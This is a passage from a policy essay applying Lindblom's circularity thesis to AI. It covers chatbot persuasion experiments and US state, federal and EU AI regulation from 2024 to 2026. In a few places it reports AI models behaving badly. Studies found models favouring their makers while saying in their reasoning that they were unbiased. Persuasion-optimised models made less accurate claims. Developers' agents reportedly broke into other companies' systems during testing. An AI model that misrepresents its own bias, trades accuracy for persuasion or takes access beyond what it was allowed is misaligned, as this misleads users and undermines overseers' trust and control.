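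Circularity is hard to detect because policy can match public opinion even when firms have shaped that opinion. Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters would favour an age-testing rule for hiring programs if nobody had tried to influence them. The software companies then run a campaign that changes the minds of a quarter of these supporters. Support falls to 45, and the legislature rejects the rule, as most voters now want. A researcher who compared opinion with policy, as Gilens and Enns did, would find that the government had done what most citizens wanted. Mark Smith found that business tends to lose without public support, but this finding doesn't explain where the support comes from. Smith thought that companies had the most influence over laws when they worked with think tanks and similar organisations to shape what Americans believe.

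On a rule like this one, a union and a charity would campaign too. Lindblom therefore expected circularity mainly on grand issues, where companies agree and few people contradict them. In a 1976 passage quoted in *Neo-Pluralism*, he and Dahl had written that the consensus in every polyarchy favours groups that are already well placed.

### Impaired thinking and a ban on corporate speech

In *Inquiry and Change* (Lindblom, 1990), Lindblom argued that citizens, politicians and social scientists all suffer from impaired thinking about society. In the 2000 interview *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he traced this impairment to elites. He said they used to protect their privileges by force, which was expensive and didn't work well for long, and gradually learned to teach respect for hierarchy, obedience and inequality instead. Nobody had to plan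 this, and the elites came to believe what they taught.

His remedy in the 1990 book was a competition of ideas. He proposed judging a society's competence by how much its members disagree about what they want. By that standard, a country where everybody accepts that employers may replace their staff with software is less competent than one where people argue about it.

By 2000 Lindblom wanted the law to stop companies from funding political campaigns, spreading political opinions, or supporting research, education or the arts. Companies can't vote, he argued, and they don't need these rights to do business. He thought markets would survive even a ban on advertising products. A ban on companies' political speech would be hard to write, since most newspapers belong to companies, and the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that a state could not stop corporations from spending to influence a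 referendum. It would also silence companies that ask for stricter rules, as Anthropic has done.

Lindblom did see one reason for hope. He thought that the roughly 5 per cent of shoppers who check the price of lettuce are enough to keep it low, and that a similarly small group of active citizens might improve a democracy. The comparison slightly overstates what those citizens can do, because a few careful shoppers can hurt a grocer just by going elsewhere, while a few careful voters still have to persuade a majority.

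### What would count as evidence?

The theory can explain almost any opinion poll. Its defenders can attribute approval of private ownership to companies having impaired people's thinking. They can also explain complaints about companies, either as complaints about ordinary issues or as a sign that the indoctrination has started to fail. Walzer thought in 1978 that it was already failing, because workers were demanding more. Polsby had much the same worry about analysts who claim to know people's real interests, and the worry applies equally to Lukes's third form of power.

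Evidence for the theory would need to show that companies' messages change people's minds, that the change lasts until they vote, and that it happens on grand issues. Finding people who had heard less from companies and wanted something different would also help.

There is some evidence that a company's messages can change minds. Cooper and Nownes (2004), in *Money well spent?*, measured people's opinions before and after they read a real ExxonMobil advertisement from the opinion page of the *New York Times*, compared them with people who hadn't read it, and found that the advertisement affected opinions. Mobil had replied to Lindblom in the same format in 1978, so that advertisement may have influenced readers too.

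But companies don't control how people react to their messages. *Selfish Corporations*, a large survey experiment in the United States, found that people led to think about corporate responsibility became more opposed to bailing companies out. A company that advertises its good deeds might therefore remind people of what they expect from it. *The Right Kind of Business Advocacy*, an article from 1985, argued that people turn against business in bad economic times, however much they know about it, so campaigns to educate them don't address the cause. That conflicts with Vogel's view that hard times help business, but on either account the economy affects opinion more than advertising does.

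*The Conspicuous Corporation* (1997), by the political scientist Neil Mitchell, is the most direct test of Lindblom's claims. Mitchell used surveys, interviews and archives from the United States and Britain to examine business's influence over public preferences, its lobbying, and politicians' concern for business confidence. He concluded that money, mobility and connections give business an advantage, but that it still often loses. If companies could reliably teach the public what to want, they should lose less often. However, Mitchell studied fights over particular policies, and Lindblom had always expected business to lose some of those.

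Most Americans don't say they trust business. Hersh (2023), in *The Political Role of Business Leaders*, asked half of the 1,000 people in a 2020 survey whether business leaders should be less involved in political advocacy, and 67 per cent of that half agreed. Only about 19 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans mostly trusted business leaders to address the country's problems. Most respondents in both parties also thought business leaders disagreed with them on all eight issues he listed, including taxes and health care.

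Yet Hersh also found evidence that the public wants more political engagement from business, with Democrats unusually likely to hold both views. People may want executives to speak up only for causes they share. They can also distrust business leaders without wanting different owners. These surveys count against the idea that Americans have learned to admire the people who run companies, but they can't show whether Americans have learned to regard private ownership as the only possibility.

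### How well chatbots persuade

Mobil had to buy newspaper space and hope that people would read its message, whereas an AI developer sells a product that hundreds of millions of people talk to every week, often about subjects they have raised.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on whether language models can change political opinions, in which 76,977 adults in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with a model. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points towards the position it argued for, compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the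 same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to rely on information, the March version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

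*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted participants' opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

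In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by 21p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most, so a shift on an opinion scale poorly predicts what somebody will do.

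When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversation, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

A remaining effect of 1.9 points is too small to decide most political arguments, but people talk to chatbots more than once. Ten conversations would probably shift someone's opinion by less than 19 points in total, because a person who has already heard the arguments has less reason to change their mind again. Nobody has yet tested repeated conversations over months. Both studies also paid people to take part, and someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday may not want to spend fourteen minutes discussing housing policy.

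These results don't necessarily favour developers. A charity for older people could use a chatbot to argue for age testing with far more voters than its staff could call. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so the charity wouldn't need a developer's permission. But most people use the big companies' products. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute rely on the same few models, the suppliers could influence the outcome by deciding which positions those models will argue for.

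### What chatbots leave out, and what they say about their makers

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

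*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from ideas the assistant had suggested. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, and its assistant was deliberately opinionated. Still, the mechanism is close to what Lindblom feared on grand issues. Suppose a personnel manager uses an assistant to draft a memo on the hiring program. The assistant suggests paragraphs on cost, speed and testing for age bias, and the manager sensibly accepts all three. If it never suggests keeping the recruiters, the manager may not think of that option, even though nobody has argued against it.

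Several studies have tested whether AI models protect the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined how popular models discuss controversies involving AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. Other companies' models didn't show as clear a pattern, so this bias isn't inevitable.

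The companies may not have intended this. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that Claude models favour Anthropic, and judged it unlikely that Anthropic wanted them to. Anthropic's document describing Claude's character discusses the company's mission at length, and Claude may have absorbed a good opinion of the company from it. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they meant to be unbiased, so asking a chatbot whether it is biased reveals little about whether it is.

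Meta's case looks a little more deliberate. *Relative Bias* (2025) asked Meta's public chatbot and Llama 4, the downloadable model behind it, ten sensitive questions about Meta. The chatbot's answers differed clearly from those of other companies' models, while Llama 4's did not. The difference probably came from something Meta added when it turned the model into a product. But ten questions are a small sample, and the addition could have been a general instruction to avoid controversy.

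Circularity depends less on intention than on the result. Lindblom never thought that elites had to conspire, and a bias that nobody at the company chose would still reach every user. But a chatbot whose answers about a lawsuit against its maker are too favorable to the company is very different from one that turns voters against regulation. None of these studies shows that a developer has used its chatbot to campaign on AI policy.

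The nearest known cases involve xAI's Grok. In February 2025, users found that its instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. Three months later, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on another unauthorised change. These episodes show that a few words from someone inside a company can alter what a chatbot tells the public about politics. Users caught both changes quickly because they were crude, but an assistant that merely left an idea out would be much harder to catch.

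Competition between AI companies gives some protection. Anyone who suspects that ChatGPT's answers are too favorable to OpenAI can ask Claude. This helps most with scandals, because rival companies' interests differ, and probably least with limits on replacing workers with AI, which no AI company has a reason to promote.

### Does hostility to AI break the circle?

AI companies do not yet seem able to shape opinion about themselves, since they would presumably have used that power to become more popular. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. By the spring of 2026 most Americans also expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and in May Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building an AI data centre in their area,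 according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

This happened as chatbot use spread, AI companies and their allies paid for campaign advertising, and the President told communities that only those who wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse a data centre. But Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, so voters heard the sort of competing messages that a pluralist would expect.

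The polls are strong evidence against a simple version of circularity, in which the public comes to like whatever business wants it to like. They also suggest that a company's message is weakest on things people can see for themselves, such as an electricity bill or a building site. Someone who relies on a chatbot to learn how a hiring program works has much less to check its answers against.

Lindblom could still answer that these are ordinary issues. A person can oppose a data centre nearby and accept one in the next state. Voters are arguing about where data centres should go, who should pay for their electricity and which taxes their owners should be exempt from, but hardly at all about whether private companies should own the most capable models. Worry about jobs comes closer to a grand issue, since it concerns what employers may do with their staff. But people can expect to lose work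 to AI without demanding a say in the decision, and so far few politicians have offered voters one.

That answer would be more convincing if pollsters had asked people about alternatives to private ownership. The polls on data centres and jobs don't show whether the public is content with it or has never considered anything else. A survey could describe several arrangements, such as public ownership, shares for every citizen, or a staff vote before an employer automates their work, and test whether support for them rises sharply once people have heard of them. If support barely changed, Polsby's explanation would look better than Lindblom's.

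Researchers could also test directly whether chatbots shape opinions about AI policy. They could give several thousand people free use of different companies' models for a year, leave a comparison group without one, and compare the groups' views at the end. They could also ask each model what a government might do about jobs lost to AI, and count how often it mentions options that all the developers would dislike.

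## 2024–2026: Voters and legislatures against the AI industry

Public hostility corrects a harm only if it leads to an enforced rule. In 2024, American states began writing rules for the biggest AI developers. Much of the industry tried to stop or soften these rules, then asked the federal government to override them all.

### California's first bill and the Senate vote

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. To win over critics, its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had already dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for lying about safety, and limited the state's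 power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. That criticism is reasonable, since the bill would have missed the hiring program, for example. But Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the kind of consideration Lindblom expected to weigh on a governor.

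Fighting bills in one state after another is expensive, so many companies wanted a single national rule. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state and local AI laws into a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* suggests that the ban had attracted so much criticism that Senate Republicans had almost no choice but to drop it. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

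### California's second bill and the President's order

That September Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. Wiener had left out the shutdown requirement and the special liability for disasters, and he dropped yearly audits before the bill passed. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of serious dangers. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead, while Anthropic endorsed the bill.

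A defender of small steps could be fairly pleased with the new law. It followed much of the advice Newsom had requested from a group of experts after the veto, and the incident reports should help legislators decide what to do next. But the companies also avoided nearly every requirement that would have burdened them much, since several already published safety frameworks.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order, after the Senate had refused to do so by legislation. The order, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), set up a group of government lawyers whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the government considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy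 statement under which existing federal law would override some state rules. EPIC, a privacy group, answered that neither the President nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws.

### What happened to Colorado's law

The pressure may have helped the industry even without a court victory. In 2024 Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that make or influence important decisions, including hiring. It was the closest thing in the country to a general age-testing rule. The law would have required companies that sold such systems, and employers that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

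xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the change removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits were not the only reason the law changed. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original, and the legislature had already postponed it once after businesses objected. After the change, employers and software companies no longer had to do most of the work the original law had required. A notice could still help the bookkeeper in the hiring case by telling her that a program had read her applications, which might lead her to ask a lawyer or her old union about it. But she still wouldn't know whether the program had marked her down for her age, and the company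 would have less reason to find out.

### New York, Illinois and the House draft

New York's RAISE Act came closer to becoming law as written. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Much of the industry wanted no state law. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators drop the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Developers must still report a serious incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

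In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill to the House of Representatives. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers that broke the safety rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

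The draft would have given the industry its national standard in return for concessions. But groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, whose network of super PACs received money from Anthropic, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. Another group he leads ran advertisements in Trahan's home state.

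The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI, so an age-testing rule for employers would have survived. The same rule for the software company might not have, because the company could reasonably have argued in court that testing a program before each release is part of developing it.

Illinois went further than California and New York. Its SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. SB 1047 had included audits, but Wiener gave them up in SB 53. Illinois adopted the requirement two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although the audits don't begin until 2028. A company that wins a concession in one state may only have postponed the requirement, which is one advantage of leaving states free to legislate and a reason for developers to want Congress to stop them.

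### The bills before Congress

The same month, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not affect most general law, protections for children, or rules for those who use AI. Developers would still face federal audits and reporting duties, but they would have one set of obligations instead of several.

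After the election, on 19 November, Trahan proposed what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption". Federal rules would become a minimum, and states could keep or pass anything more protective. The industry would lose most of what it wanted from a national law, because a company operating in every state would still have to satisfy the strictest one. Lawyers would probably spend years arguing over which of two different rules protects people more.

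None of this was law in early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote by mid-September. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. A bill to stop data centres from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households then failed, and its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, lost his seat.

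Any bill still unfinished when the old Congress ends in early January has to start again. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Democrats won about 255 of the 435 House seats and at least 54 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the party will be up to six short. If President Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes. The Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and as many as 13 in the Senate. Lindblom complained in 1979 about this kind of accumulation of vetoes. These vetoes also protect state laws, because a Republican bill to preempt them would face the same obstacles.

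### Forty of forty-one

Voters acted more directly on data centres. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the votes took place in ten states, with 21 in Ohio. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, removed their mayor and two city commissioners for supporting the project and approved an outright ban.

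Some of these votes have more legal force than others. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists bans on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a Wisconsin community's rule that developments costing over $450 million need voters' approval, and several measures in Illinois and New Jersey that were only advisory. The 41 places weren't a random sample of the country, because a question about data centres mostly reaches the ballot where people are already upset about one. But an NBC News exit poll found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, so opinion in these places was probably not very different from opinion elsewhere.

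Candidates for governor who had promised to restrict data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott after calling for a halt to data-centre construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Six weeks before the vote, Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data-centre permits. He seems to have been guessing what voters would tolerate, as officials in Gary had guessed what a steel company would tolerate.

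Georgia's result may matter more in the long run. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, giving them control for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates what power companies charge. It can raise the rates data centres pay, see what happens to household bills and change the rates again, which is the kind of incremental correction Lindblom described. The Texas legislature, by contrast, normally meets for a few months every second year, so a bad law passed in 2027 would normally stand until the next regular session in 2029.

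The industry can still build data centres. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites Politico's view that the midterm results are "unlikely" to stop their spread but could make them more expensive, and that companies may move to friendlier states. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. The rest is planned elsewhere, but moving a project takes time and some sites have power connections that are hard to replace.

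### Did voters punish supporters of AI?

In the NBC poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though they could presumably say the same of several other issues. *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King 2026) cites a much larger survey, of roughly 100,000 voters, in which the cost of living and the war with Iran were the main reasons for the result. Concerns about AI and the cost of living overlap, since Democratic candidates often blamed data centres for higher electricity bills.

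Newsweek's evidence looks stronger. The magazine scored every member of Congress on their votes and public statements, from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 (87 per cent) were boosters.

That number means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If 87 per cent of the winners were boosters too, voters made no distinction. Newsweek's article doesn't give the figure. The nearest substitute comes from NOTUS, which sorted 118 Republicans in both chambers by a different and admittedly subjective method and found nearly 70 per cent of them generally positive about AI. If 70 per cent of House Republicans are boosters and AI had no effect on who lost, a random group of 15 losers would include about ten or eleven boosters, and 13 or more about one time in eight. If the true share is 80 per cent, it would include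 13 or more about two times in five. The result is therefore only weakly surprising, even before allowing for other factors that made some seats vulnerable.

The count was also early. It covered results known the morning after the election, when many close races were undecided.

The national vote also swung heavily towards the Democrats. According to King, Democratic candidates won 56.1 per cent of the vote to the Republicans' 42.4, a lead of almost 14 points. In 2024 the Republicans had won the House vote by nearly three points. If every district had moved by the same amount, a Republican who won by 12 points in 2024 would have lost by about four in 2026, whatever their position on AI. To find an effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare boosters and sceptics in districts that had been equally close in 2024.

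Politicians may not wait for that research. The day after Newsweek's article, legislators across the country could read that supporting AI had cost people their seats. On 11 November Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, backed a national moratorium on data centres. Before the election, politicians had instead feared seeming critical of AI. When NOTUS asked members of Congress to check how it had classified them, so many Democrats' staff objected to the label "critical" that about a dozen Democrats ended up in another category.

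### Europe's delay and its first test

The European Union has the kind of general AI law that Congress has not passed. Its AI Act, published in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing among job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

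A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could therefore face a European fine of $600 million, while New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals 26 minutes of that developer's revenue.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply on the same day as its powers over general-purpose models. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year pause in the main obligations. The EU changed the law in June 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that most high-risk systems now have 16 extra months, and that other deadlines moved to August 2028. The start date for the powers over general-purpose models did not change. Most of the companies that asked for the pause buy or use AI rather than build frontier models, so Europe's AI-dependent firms got much of what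 they wanted, while American developers got less.

Business pressure wasn't the only cause of the delay. The technical standards for complying with the act were late, and it would have been odd to fine companies for not meeting unfinished standards. The act's substance also changed less than its timetable. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act regulates too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that the EU had only gained time. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the EU simplified the duties of smaller organisations but tightened the rules on AI-made sexual images of people who had not consented.

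In the hiring case, the delay means that the software company doesn't have to manage the risk of bias, examine its training data or arrange for human oversight under this law until December 2027, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers. By then, more employers may have let their recruiters go.

The powers over general-purpose models were first tested within weeks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and it exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. If the lawyers are right,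 the EU will have found a gap in its law less than a year after the rules became enforceable, and could close it in the next revision.

### Another 1970s?

In 2026, as in the defeats of business that Vogel described, politicians of both parties began competing to look tough on an unpopular industry. Nixon and Congress once did the same over clean air, but the competition over AI has so far produced much less.

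| Measure | How opponents or officials weakened it | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it | No |
| California's SB 53 | No audits or special liability for disasters | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination | Replaced by a law based on notice | No, the original never took effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | Smaller fines, no ban on releasing risky models | No, from January 2027 |
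| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start a year after the rest | No, from January 2027 |
| Federal rules for frontier developers | Still a bill | No |
| Local votes on data centres | Some were only advisory | Varies by town |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Lawyers dispute their reach | Yes, since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed by 16 months or more | Mostly not, from December 2027 |

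By the mid-1970s the United States had national standards, tens of thousands of federal staff to enforce them, and laws that let citizens sue when agencies missed a deadline. The California and New York laws leave enforcement to state officials, so an applicant who thinks a developer has hidden a danger can't sue under either. The comparison is a little unfair, because the laws of the 1970s took about ten years to pass, the new Congress hasn't met, and a supporter of car safety in 1965 could also have pointed to very little progress.

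A rule that takes effect may also change less than lawmakers hoped. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias by race and sex, but not age. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. Many of the others may not have been required to, since the law applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. That makes it nearly impossible for an outsider to tell which employers are breaking the law.

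Data centres are also an unusually easy target. People can see one, hear its cooling fans and compare this year's electricity bill with last year's. Neighbours can meet in a school hall, so much of Olson's collective action problem disappears. Ruddock describes Conserve Ohio, a movement with supporters from both parties that backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, all of which passed. A biased hiring program is harder to oppose locally because it isn't tied to one site. If Piqua keeps Meta out, the company behind the hiring program can still run it on computers in another state, and every applicant will get the same score as before.

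Rules on catastrophic risk have also fared better than rules on hiring. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws aimed at disasters, though voters can't foresee those either. These laws had persistent advocates, including researchers, donors and one of the leading developers, and they put duties on only a handful of companies. Legislators replaced or postponed Colorado's law and Europe's high-risk rules, which would have reached thousands of ordinary employers, banks and software firms.

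The anger about data centres could still help with less visible harms. From January, Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers, and those committees can demand documents without 60 votes or the President's signature. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Most of the subpoenas will probably concern electricity, tax breaks and the escaped agents. But a committee could also subpoena a hiring program's scores and compare them with the applicants' ages.
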